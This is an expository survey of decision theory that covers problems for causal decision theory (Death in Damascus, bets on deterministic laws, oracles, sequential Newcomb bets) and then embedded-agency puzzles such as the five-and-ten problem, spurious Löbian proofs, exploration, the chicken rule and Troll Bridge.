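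FDT also can't be applied without the missing details. *Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses Murder Lesion, in which 20% of people have a lesion that makes them more likely to shoot at a tyrant and certain to miss. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A lesion can't change what a fixed function returns for a given input, so an FDT agent has to know how else it affects whether she shoots. If it makes some people shoot or hold back without consulting FDT at all, she should shoot. In the cases she controls, her chance of having the lesion is still 20%, so the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Other accounts of how the lesion works could give other answers.

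The usual statement of Newcomb's problem is incomplete. A predictor that is "right 99% of the time" might look at your eyes or simulate your thoughts, and FDT, for one, gives different answers in the two cases. But filling in the details would not end the dispute. If Neal's predictor kept its records up to date and a government taught everyone EDT, the records would soon show people taking one box, the predictor would fill the boxes, and EDT would win on Sjölander's measure. Neal would still advise each participant to take both, because that person's box is already closed. Sjölander is advising a policymaker, who can still affect what goes into it. They could agree on every detail of the mechanism and still leave open whether a theory of rational choice is supposed to answer the participant's question or the policymaker's.

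## What remains open if two-boxing is right

Suppose causalists are right that the participant in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes. A CDT agent reaches this answer by holding fixed whatever her choice cannot affect. In some other problems, the same method gives an answer that changes as soon as she accepts it, or one that looks plainly wrong. In others, it is unclear how to apply the method. Causalists themselves found several of these problems.

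### Choices that undermine themselves

In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper published in 1978, you must travel to either Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city you will choose and is already waiting there, and nothing you do now will change where he is. Survival is worth 1 and death 0. Suppose, as Gallow does in *Decision and foreknowledge*, that Death is never wrong. Your credence that he is in Aleppo then equals your credence that you will go there.

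| Your credence that you will go to Aleppo | CDT value of Aleppo | CDT value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If you are 90% confident that you will go to Aleppo, you should go to Damascus. But once you notice that you have changed your plans, your confidence that you will go to Aleppo drops to 10%, and now you should go there. Whichever city you settle on, the other looks better. An EDT agent doesn't have this problem because she expects to die in either city, so both are worth 0 and she can go to either.

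No theory can save someone from a perfect predictor who wants them dead, so this case may just be bad luck. Andy Egan's 2007 psychopath button case is harder to dismiss because one option seems clearly right. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. He would much rather live among psychopaths than die, so it seems he should not press it.

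Suppose pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. If *s* is his credence that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth 10(1 − *s*) − 90*s*, or 10 − 100*s*. Pressing can't turn him into a psychopath, so a CDT agent uses whatever *s* he has now. If it is 5%, pressing is worth 5, and according to CDT he should press. But once he decides to press, *s* might rise to 95%, and pressing is then worth −85. Egan thought it irrational to press, and most people who hear the story agree.

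One reply is that a rational choice must be what Jeffrey called *ratifiable*, meaning that no alternative looks better on the assumption that you have decided on it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but one-boxing is not. Someone who knows she has decided on one box should expect the million to be there, and taking both would then get her another $1,000. Pressing the button isn't ratifiable either, which seems to be the right result in Egan's case. But not pressing also fails the test, because if deciding not to press lowers *s* to 1%, pressing is worth 9. In Damascus, neither city is ratifiable. If rationality requires a ratifiable choice, then neither Paul nor the traveller has a rational option, even though each of them has to do something.

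Gallow's 2021 draft of *Decision and Foreknowledge* describes a more permissive approach, due to Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce. You lean towards whichever act currently looks better, update your beliefs on that leaning, and repeat until your expectations about what you will do stop changing. At this equilibrium, all the acts you might still perform have equal utility, and Joyce allows you to pick any of them. The traveller reaches equilibrium at 50%. If *s* rises steadily from 1% when Paul is sure that he won't press to 95% when he is sure that he will, he reaches equilibrium when he is about 9.6% confident of pressing. At that point *s* is 10% and both options are worth 0, so Paul may press.

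Gallow's objection uses a case called Cake in Damascus. Your fairy godmother has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo or Damascus and left a cake in that city. The value of going to each city equals your credence that you will go there, so the slightest lean towards Aleppo makes Aleppo look better, which makes you lean further. You end up certain that you will go to Aleppo, and going to Damascus counts as irrational. If you had leaned towards Damascus at the start, going to Aleppo would have counted as irrational instead. But if you went to Damascus despite the prohibition, you would have excellent evidence that the cake was there, and the prohibition would lift. Gallow finds this unacceptable because violating a rational prohibition should not be enough to lift it.

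Gallow regards this sensitivity to your own predictions as a fault in CDT, and has proposed a revision elsewhere. But he thinks CDT compares the options correctly. If you are on the road to Aleppo, going to Damascus would save your life, and a friend who could see Death waiting in Aleppo would agree. Gallow concludes that it can be rational to choose an option you know to be worse than another. A causalist who accepts this still needs to explain how to choose, even with a correct account of what each act would achieve.

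### When the past and the laws settle your choice

In Damascus, nobody disputes what would have happened if you had gone the other way, but even this is unclear if the laws of nature are deterministic. Deterministic laws and the complete state of the world at any one time fix what happens at every other time. You can't influence the distant past or the laws, so a CDT agent should hold both fixed. But Schwarz (2014) points out in *Decision-making under determinism* that the past and the laws together entail what you will do, so you can't hold both fixed and still vary your choice.

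Arif Ahmed based several counterexamples to CDT on this conflict, and Elga generalised them in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021). Elga, a causalist, confesses that he finds three claims appealing but can't accept them all.

His first case is "Betting on the laws". Let D be the claim that some particular deterministic regularities, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, are laws without exceptions. Your evidence favours D, so your credence in it is above 50%. You can endorse D by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down, and you care only about endorsing truths and denying falsehoods. You are certain that your choice won't affect whether D is true.

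In "Newcomb on the past", you have the same beliefs and options but care about something else. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You strongly want H to be true, which is worth M to you, and slightly prefer to keep your hand down, which is worth T. You can't affect H, because it is about the year 1900. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with M as the million and T as the thousand, and keeping your hand down corresponds to taking both boxes.

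Elga's three claims are:

- **Bet.** "Betting on the laws" is a possible situation, and in it you should endorse D.
- **Two-box.** "Newcomb on the past" is a possible situation, and in it you should keep your hand down.
- **Suppositional.** Some theory gets all such cases right by valuing each act at its expected value on the supposition that you perform it.

Someone could reject Bet by holding that your choice influences the laws, or by holding that you needn't bet on what you think is probably true. Neither has much appeal on its own. Two-box follows from the dominance argument that persuades causalists in the original problem. Suppositional covers EDT, which supposes an act by conditioning on it, and also the standard versions of CDT, which ask what would happen if you performed it. The proof that the three claims conflict can be put in four steps:

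1. By Two-box, you should keep your hand down however large M is compared with T. So H can't be more probable on the supposition that you raise your hand than on the supposition that you keep it down, or a large enough M would make raising it better.
2. If you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true as well. So on the supposition that you raise it, D is at most as probable as H.
3. If you keep your hand down and H is true, D must be false. So on the supposition that you keep it down, H is at most as probable as the falsity of D.
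4. Together, these steps make D on the supposition that you endorse it at most as probable as not-D on the supposition that you deny it. Endorsing D is therefore no better than denying it, which contradicts Bet.

The proof doesn't depend on how a theory handles supposition, so it also applies to theories that nobody has thought of yet. Evidentialists can reject Two-box. Elga adds a shorter argument for causalists, who would most like to leave the probabilities of both H and D unchanged whichever act they suppose. They can't do this if, for example, their credence is 90% in D and 60% in H. D can be true only if H is true, on the supposition that you raise your hand, and only if H is false, on the supposition that you keep it down. If the probabilities are the same under both suppositions, D can't be more probable than H or than not-H, so its probability can't be above 50%.

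On David Lewis's standard account of counterfactuals, if you had acted differently, the past would have been the same until just before your act, when a small "miracle" would have broken the laws. This has an odd consequence for anyone who bets on a deterministic theory by endorsing or denying it. Suppose the theory is true and you are about to endorse it. If you had denied it instead, a miracle would have happened, so the theory would have been false and your denial true. A CDT agent who reasons this way never has more reason to endorse the theory than to deny it, however strong the evidence for it.

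Cian Dorr instead holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary, perhaps only very slightly. His account supports endorsing the theory. But in "Newcomb on the past", you could then reason that if you raised your hand, the world of 1900 would have been of the kind you want. You would therefore raise it and give up Two-box. Elga suggests that a defender of this view might tolerate that result because the agent's desires are so eccentric.

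### Three repairs and what they cost

Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the standard test for counterfactuals rather than CDT. They say the test makes the truth of deterministic laws "modally fragile", because the laws would fail if you did anything else. Kment describes their two proposed repairs in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. One is to let the nearest world in which you act differently keep the actual past and laws, even though such a world is impossible. The other is to deny that the bet on the laws is a genuine decision problem, which puts it outside the scope of decision theory.

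They treat bets on the past separately. In one of Ahmed's cases, P is the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together make it impossible for you to raise your arm now. You are certain of determinism, and you can accept either of two bets.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

A CDT agent can't affect P, so she uses the same credence *q* in it for both acts. She values raising her arm at 11*q* − 1 dollars and keeping it down at 11*q* − 10, so raising it is better by $9 whatever *q* is. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, and if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. Sandgren and Williamson propose that rational agents give no weight to outcomes that they take to involve a violation of the laws. Here those outcomes are winning $10 by raising her arm and losing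 $10 by keeping it down. If she ignores them, the CDT agent keeps her arm down.

Kment agrees with this verdict but gives a counterexample to the proposal. Yesterday somebody tossed a coin with a 60% chance of tails, and you don't know how it landed. Raising your arm now wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Winning and losing are both compatible with the laws whichever act you choose, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule removes nothing. On the usual calculation, raising your arm is worth 0.6*q* + 0.4 and keeping it down is worth 0.6*q*, so raising it is better. Yet if you raise it, P is false and you win only if the coin landed heads, which has a 40% chance. Keeping it down gives you a 60% chance of winning, because P is then true and you need only tails. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*,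 also doubts that Sandgren and Williamson's theory recommends two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem, which was one of its aims.

Excluding the awkward cases from decision theory also creates a problem. Joyce argues that if determinism is true, you don't really have a choice in a case like Ahmed's, so you should evaluate your options on the assumption that it is false. Kment replies with another bet, in which you are almost certain that determinism is true. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, you should bet against determinism to win $1, ignoring the possibility you are almost certain of.

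Kment's own repair changes what a causalist holds fixed. You should accept every fact that you are certain your decision doesn't affect, and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all such facts. If you are certain that these facts determine your act, this amounts to following EDT. If you are certain that they don't, it amounts to following CDT. In between, you take a weighted average:

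value of A = *w* × (EDT value of A if your act is determined) + (1 − *w*) × (CDT value of A if it is not)

Here *w* is your credence that the facts beyond your influence determine your act, given that they leave A possible. This formula handles Ahmed's bet on the past, the version with the coin, and at least the ordinary versions of the bet on the laws.

It also changes the answer to Newcomb's problem. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is better by $979,000 if your act is determined, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 if it is not. Taking one box therefore has the higher value once *w* passes 1/980. If you think you are as likely to take one box as two, a credence in determinism of just over 0.2% is enough. Few causalists could rule out determinism so firmly. Kment discusses a related objection, that becoming certain of determinism changes the values abruptly, while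 becoming certain of something very close to determinism doesn't change them at all. He replies that the probabilities on which the values depend change just as abruptly. This may be a good defence of his theory, but it does little to help someone who adopted CDT in order to take both boxes.

Other responses are less drastic. Schwarz, in a later post, *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, doesn't share Ahmed's intuition about the past and thinks that raising your hand looks like the better choice. He shares the intuition about the laws, though, and concedes that the repairs, including one he had suggested, have drawbacks. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies to Elga by treating laws as predictors and appealing to how a CDT agent's evaluations shift as she learns what she is likely to do. These shifts cause the trouble in Damascus, so her reply is only as secure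 as the causalist's answer to that problem. Elga himself mentions that one could use different rules of supposition for different decisions, holding the laws fixed in one case and the past in the other. But then one would have to say which rule applies when a single decision involves both.

### News from the future

Lewis thought decisions made with foreknowledge were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". You have foreknowledge, in Gallow's sense, when a future event causes your knowledge of it, as it might if an oracle could see ahead. Gallow argues that none of these decisions is a new problem for CDT, because some aren't problems at all, some are problems for theories of supposition, and others are old problems in a new form.

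In one of Gallow's examples, Santa has left one present for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either present, and an oracle tells you that the one you choose will contain the toy. A CDT agent who wants the toy has no reason to prefer either present, since the sticker can't change what is inside. Gallow agrees, though putting the sticker on your own present is tempting and Christopher Hitchcock's decision theory requires it. Suppose your sister would pay $90 to put the sticker on her own present, and you can see that the toy is already in it. She would get the toy even if she didn't pay. A causalist who says that taking one box only gives you good news about the million has to say that putting the sticker on your own present only gives you good news about the toy.

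The next case does look bad for CDT. A fair coin is about to be flipped, and for $50 you can buy a ticket that pays $150 if it lands heads. The oracle tells you that it will land tails. Several versions of CDT use the objective chance of an outcome given your act as the probability that the act would bring it about. The chance of heads is still 50%, so buying the ticket has an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25. On these versions, you should buy it even though you know you will lose. Jack Spencer avoids this result by saying that the oracle's knowledge changes the chance.

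Gallow leaves the chance at 50% and argues that the rule for supposing is at fault. He draws on an observation by Sidney Morgenbesser. Suppose you turn down a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had bet, not merely that you would have had a 50% chance. We hold the result fixed because betting wouldn't have affected it. Gallow generalizes this to the principle that whatever is causally independent of your choice would have been the same if you had chosen differently. With the coin held at tails, buying the ticket means a certain loss of $50, so a CDT agent turns it down.

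This principle gives the right answer about the ticket, but it also causes the trouble under determinism. The distant past and the laws are both causally independent of your choice, and Elga showed that no ordinary rule of supposition can preserve your probabilities for both once you think a particular kind of determinism is more likely than not. So the principle that lets CDT handle the oracle case needs an unusual theory of supposition.

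Gallow's draft also has an example of an old problem in a new form. You must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If you flip the black one, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white one, you win and lose nothing. The oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. You may feel that this settles the matter in favour of the white coin. But if you are in fact going to flip the white coin, the oracle's news was about that coin, and flipping the black one would have had an expected value of $30. If you are in fact going to flip the black one, you will lose $90. With a credence of *b* that you will flip it, the black coin is worth

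$30(1 − *b*) − $90*b* = $30 − $120*b*

This is positive when *b* is below 25% and negative when it is above. If you lean towards the black coin, the white one looks better, and if you lean far enough towards the white coin, the black one looks better, as in Death in Damascus. In a similar case, which works like Cake in Damascus, an oracle tells a soldier that he will survive a battle, and the soldier then decides whether to buy armour.

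Gallow makes a good case that foreknowledge adds no new problem for CDT. But this should reassure causalists only a little, because Gallow himself thinks the old problem remains.

### One choice after another

Ahmed has also used sequences of choices to argue against CDT. A version of Newcomb's problem with small prizes shows how such an argument can work. The transparent box holds $10, the opaque box holds $100 or nothing, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. After choosing your boxes but before opening them, you must also bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that she was right wins $25 if she was and loses $75 if she wasn't. A bet that she was wrong wins $75 if she was and loses $25 if she wasn't.

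A CDT agent who expects to take both boxes is 90% confident that the opaque one is empty. Whichever boxes she takes, she will think that the predictor was probably right and bet on that. Taking both boxes and making this bet gets her $35 for certain. Taking one box and making the same bet has an expected value of 0.1 × $125 − 0.9 × $75 = −$55. So she takes both boxes and bets that the predictor was right, although a different pair of choices would have made her more money whatever the prediction was.

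| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes, then bet that she was right | $110 − $75 = $35 | $10 + $25 = $35 |
| One box, then bet that she was wrong | $100 − $25 = $75 | $0 + $75 = $75 |

This is awkward for a causalist because dominance was her reason for taking both boxes. She can answer that each of her choices is the best one available when she makes it, and that she never had the chance to choose the better sequence. When she chooses her boxes, she isn't yet choosing her bet. If she took only one box, she would then be 90% confident that the predictor was right, so she would refuse to bet that it was wrong.

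That answer is consistent, but it leaves her willing to pay up to $40 to bind herself to the better sequence. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, binding yourself to one box helps only if you do it before the prediction. Here it helps even afterwards, with the contents of the box already fixed, so she can't blame a predictor who rewards irrationality. What stands between her and the other $40 is her own later choice. (If she had expected to take one box, she would have taken it and bet that the predictor was right, because the case also has the self-reinforcing structure of the cake.)

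### Supposing an act that will not happen

Even if two-boxing is right, a causalist still needs a theory of what would have happened if she had chosen differently. The ticket example shows that this theory can't rely on the chances alone, and Elga's proof shows that no ordinary rule of supposition gets both the laws and the past right. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, traces the trouble to the standard theory of counterfactuals, on which any different choice in a deterministic world would have required either a violation of the laws or a different distant past. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, outlines a semantics on which, if you had chosen differently, the laws would not have been violated and the universe would have begun in the same state. A causalist wants to say both of these things. But if determinism is true,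 no possible world with the actual laws and the actual past contains a different choice, so she can't interpret them in the usual way, as descriptions of the nearest world where you choose differently.

The causalist therefore has less of an advantage over functional decision theory (FDT) than it first seemed. An FDT agent has to suppose that a fixed function returns an output it doesn't return, which is logically impossible. The causalist supposes an act, such as raising her hand, that isn't contradictory in itself. Her supposition becomes impossible only when she adds the past and the laws of nature, but her own method requires her to add both.

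In Death in Damascus, a better theory of counterfactuals wouldn't help the traveller decide where to go, because everyone already agrees that he would have lived if he had gone to the other city. Nor would it help Paul, who knows exactly what the button would do to him if he were a psychopath. Both have difficulty because they are trying to choose while using their beliefs about what they will choose.

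## An agent that knows its own choice

The traveller in Death in Damascus can't settle on a city because whichever one he expects to choose, the other looks better. An agent that can work out exactly what it will do has a different problem, because it may have no sensible way to evaluate the acts it won't perform. This problem can arise without a predictor, even in a choice between five dollars and ten.

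### Agents inside their worlds

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He interacts with it only by pressing buttons and seeing pixels, so he can treat the game as a function from inputs to outputs, work out what each sequence of button presses would produce, and choose the best one. Because he is not part of the game, he never has to think about himself, though he may have to learn which game he is playing.

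Emmy is inside the world she acts on. The same stuff makes up both her and her surroundings, some of those surroundings may resemble her, and her choice is just another fact about the world. An *embedded agent* is an agent like Emmy, one that is part of the world it models and acts on. (It is also smaller than that world, which causes difficulties of its own.)

Most formal theories of choice suit Alexei because they assume that some function *f*(*a*) is given, and the best act *a* is the one for which it is highest. Demski and Garrabrant's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI's hypotheses include every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so none of those environments can contain it. Emmy has no function to maximise. She does only one thing in her world, and it isn't clear what makes that thing better than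 the things she doesn't do.

Suppose Emmy has to choose between $5 and $10 and is certain that she will take the $10. To find the EDT value of taking the $5, she needs probabilities conditional on taking it:

P(gets $5 | takes $5) = P(gets $5 & takes $5) / P(takes $5) = 0/0

Suppose an agent choosing between two bills is already certain which one it will take. Calculating the expected value of taking the other bill then requires dividing by zero, so the agent can't compare the two. Standard probability theory makes this problem hard to avoid, because it requires an agent to assign probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a given program returns on a given input. An agent that knows its own program and its inputs should therefore be certain of its choice before making it.

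Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, avoids the zero by separating the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions. The belief-forming part never rules out any decision entirely, because the decision-making part might change slightly between inspection and use. This gives every act a conditional expectation, but Hoang proves that the agent may still expect to choose badly. Suppose the agent may take one of *n* closed boxes. A predictor knows how likely the agent thinks it is to take each box, and puts a prize in the first box whose probability is 1/*n* or less. There must be such a box, because *n* probabilities that add up to 1 can't all exceed 1/*n*. The agent can work out where the prize is, so it knows that taking any other box would be a mistake. If there are ten boxes, it is still at least 90% confident that it will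 take one of the others.

Hoang's agent is in much the same position as the traveller, again because of a predictor. The problem in the next case doesn't depend on a predictor.

### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, you may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and you care only about money. CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT are all meant to recommend the $10. Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that an agent that reasons by proof about its own program might choose wrongly here. Vladimir Slepnev built an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent receives a proof that some act is best, checks it, and performs the act if the proof is valid. A malicious supplier of proofs can give it a valid one that leads it to perform the worse act.

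Demski and Garrabrant's version doesn't need the malicious supplier. It consists of two programs, each of which can refer to the other's source code:

- **The universe, U.** If the agent returns 10, return 10. If the agent returns 5, return 5.
- **The agent, A.** Spend some time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns *x*, and if A returns 10 then U returns *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. On finding one in which *x* is greater than *y*, return 5. Otherwise, return 10.

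The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. If it searches long enough for a proof, it always takes the $5, even though its rule looks sensible and you would expect no such proof to exist.

The reason is Löb's theorem, from 1955. It applies to formal systems, such as Peano arithmetic, that can express claims about their own proofs. Write □P for "P has a proof". You might hope that such a system could prove, of every sentence P, that if P has a proof then P is true. According to Löb's theorem, it can do this only for sentences that it can prove anyway:

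□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if you can prove that a proof of P would imply P, you can prove P. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* includes a puzzle that misstates the theorem as (□P → P) → P. If P has no proof, then □P is false, which makes □P → P true, and P follows. Since 2 = 1 has no proof, this reasoning would show that 2 = 1. It fails because the real theorem requires a proof of □P → P, not just its truth.

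Now let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". The second half looks absurd, but the agent can prove the whole sentence:

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10. In classical logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so any conditional with a false first part is true. The second half of P is therefore true as well.
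5. So if P has a proof, P is true. This argument relies only on the source code of the two programs, so the agent's formal system can prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has correctly proved that if it returns 10 it gets nothing, but this is true only because it doesn't return 10. For the same reason, it is also true that if it returns 10 it gets a million dollars. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that returning 10 gets it nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the $5. More time to think won't correct the error, since the agent makes it only when it has enough time to find the proof.

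Nobody has predicted the agent's choice, no copies of the agent exist, and it knows everything about its situation. One-boxers and two-boxers agree that it should take the $10, so settling their dispute wouldn't solve the problem, which is that the agent has no way to evaluate the bill it doesn't take.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making $10 the default and $5 the response to a proof. A fairer agent would take whichever bill was worth more according to the first proofs it found. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the actual value of each bill has a short proof. But if someone rewrites U to do the same thing in a more convoluted way, those proofs get longer and the spurious ones hardly do, so the agent may find a spurious one first.

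Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the error to the comparison between acts. An agent that is satisfied with any act it can prove will get it at least $7 can't be led to the $5 in this way, because it relies only on a conditional about the act it performs, and the first part of that conditional is true. An agent that wants the best act also has to prove something about the act it rejects. A more modest agent might stick to a fallback unless it could prove that another act was better. But it would still have to evaluate the fallback while rejecting it, so it could end up with $5 even if its fallback were the $10.

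The natural objection is that decisions require a different kind of "if". CDT's counterfactuals, read in the usual way, don't provide it, because a program that returns 5 doesn't return 10 on the same input in any possible world. The agent needs a *logical counterfactual*, a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible, and most accounts of counterfactuals don't cover these.

To us, it seems obvious what the agent would get if it took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because we look at the problem from outside. We imagine putting different agents into the same situation, so we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which is most of what solving the problem takes. A person who thinks about herself from the inside can also have strange beliefs. If she knows that she will take the $10, she may think that she would take the $5 only if she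 were blind. This does her no harm because the $5 still looks worse, but the program has an equally strange belief about the better option. The problem interests Demski and Garrabrant because people solve it easily and nobody knows how to write down what they are doing, not because they worry that intelligent machines will fail to pick up money.

### Uncertainty and experience

A little uncertainty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. People often suggest it would, because an agent that knows its program perfectly still can't be sure of the hardware it runs on. But an agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can still produce the spurious proof for the case where it does.

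Uncertainty can also give an act a well-defined value that makes no sense. Suppose you are confident that you almost always take the left-hand path. A cosmic ray could damage your circuits and send you right, but you would then be insane, with many other bad consequences. You therefore expect things to go badly conditional on going right, so you go left. If this is why you always go left, you have made a mistake, because you have learned nothing about the right-hand path.

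Experience doesn't necessarily help either, as Garrabrant explains in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before it can prove or refute them, and its probabilities become coherent in the limit. It works like a betting market whose prices are the probabilities, where traders who bet badly on sentences lose money and influence. Garrabrant considers an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and each time takes the bill with the higher expected payoff at the market's prices.

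Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 and less if it takes the $10. The agent takes the $5. The trader was right about the $5, and its bet about the $10 is void because the agent didn't take it. The trader has lost nothing, so it can do the same in every later round. Garrabrant calls this obstacle "untaken actions are not observable". A reasoner can meet the formal standard for a logical inductor without ever learning what the $10 is worth.

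A commenter suggested forcing the market to give each act some minimum probability. That wouldn't be enough, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, whatever the market expects. Other replies noted that Garrabrant's result involves a rich and hostile trader, which is close to a worst case. They added that an improved inductor that was certain of everything already proved would solve this example, because the value of each bill is easy to prove. The obstacle matters more in problems where the agent can't prove the results of its acts and has to generalise from experience.

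The standard remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent acts at random with some small probability ε. An exploring agent soon learns what the $10 is worth and takes it in all but about a fraction ε of rounds. But a single random act could be disastrous. The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

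Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration, because taking an action unpredictably can have different results from taking it predictably. In their example, you are applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read your source code. She wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. She can't foresee a random theft, and may not think a single anomaly is worth punishing, so stealing as an experiment could be profitable. But if you stole as a matter of course, she would know and wouldn't hire you.

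In Garrabrant's version, the agent receives a reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, so neither can tell when the agent will explore. Whatever the predictor expects, the agent gets more when it explores by taking the $10 than when it explores by taking the $5. The agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent misses the larger reward.

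Garrabrant counts this as a failure, but a causal decision theorist could call it a success. Random exploration separates an act from its usual causes, as a randomised trial separates a drug from patients' reasons for taking it, so it measures what the act causes. Taking the $10 in Garrabrant's example is like taking both boxes, which two-boxers think is correct. Exploration can therefore solve the five-and-ten problem, but the agent learns to take both boxes if the predictor can't foresee the exploration, so a one-boxer needs a different solution.

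### Acting against your own predictions

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov proposed an agent that, before it evaluates anything, looks for a proof that it won't perform some act. If it finds one, it performs that act at once. Otherwise, it looks for proofs of what each act leads to and picks the act with the best result. Slepnev described this agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). He calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", and others call it the chicken rule. He gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given sentence has a proof, so the agent doesn't have to limit its search.

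The rule blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The source code of U is enough to prove that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10. If the formal system could also prove that the agent would get $0, it could prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, since the agent can't get both amounts. But the agent would respond to this proof by taking the $10, so the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove that taking the $10 yields $0. By the same argument, Slepnev's agent takes one box in a version of Newcomb's problem written as a program.

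The philosopher Amanda Askell describes a human counterpart in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). Bob is inclined to do the opposite of whatever a prediction machine shows him, so either the machine will be wrong or Bob won't rebel. Askell notes that Bob could do without the machine if he were good at predicting himself and inclined to do the opposite of what he predicted. An agent with the chicken rule is like the Bob who predicts himself. It is still deterministic, and a stronger formal system might predict its choice, but its own system can't.

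Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, finds the chicken rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule. Yet he proves that something like it is unavoidable for one class of simple agents, which know the order in which they look for proofs. Such an agent can be sure of choosing the best act only if it starts by looking, for every act, for a proof that the act leads to an outcome at least as good as the best possible one. A proof that the agent won't perform an act then makes the act look excellent instead of worthless, which has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen considers this result weak evidence that agents certain of every logical truth may have to limit their self-knowledge.

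The rule is harder to apply to agents that use probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent performs any act to which it assigns probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this version may raise the act's probability only from 0 to an infinitesimal. Troll Bridge gives a more serious reason for doubt.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised the problem in purely logical terms. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, one act yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other always yields 5. The agent takes the first act only if it can prove that doing so yields 10.

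The story that gave the problem its name came later. You can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where you are, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if you cross for a bad reason, and that is worth −10. In the version that causes trouble for EDT, the agent is certain of everything it can prove and follows three rules:

- If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses.
- If it assigns probability 0 to staying, it stays.
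- Otherwise, it takes the act with the higher conditional expected value, and stays if they are equal.

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. If the agent's logic is consistent, that never happens, so the agent could cross because it expected to do well and receive 10. But let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

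1. Suppose C has a proof. The agent is then certain of C, so crossing can't have the higher expected value.
2. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be following the first rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if C has a proof, C is true. The agent can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can prove C.

The agent stays where it is, certain that crossing would be a disaster. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the risk that the agent's logic is inconsistent, so the agent isn't just being careful about a small chance. If the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, the agent would still give up the 10 points to avoid it.

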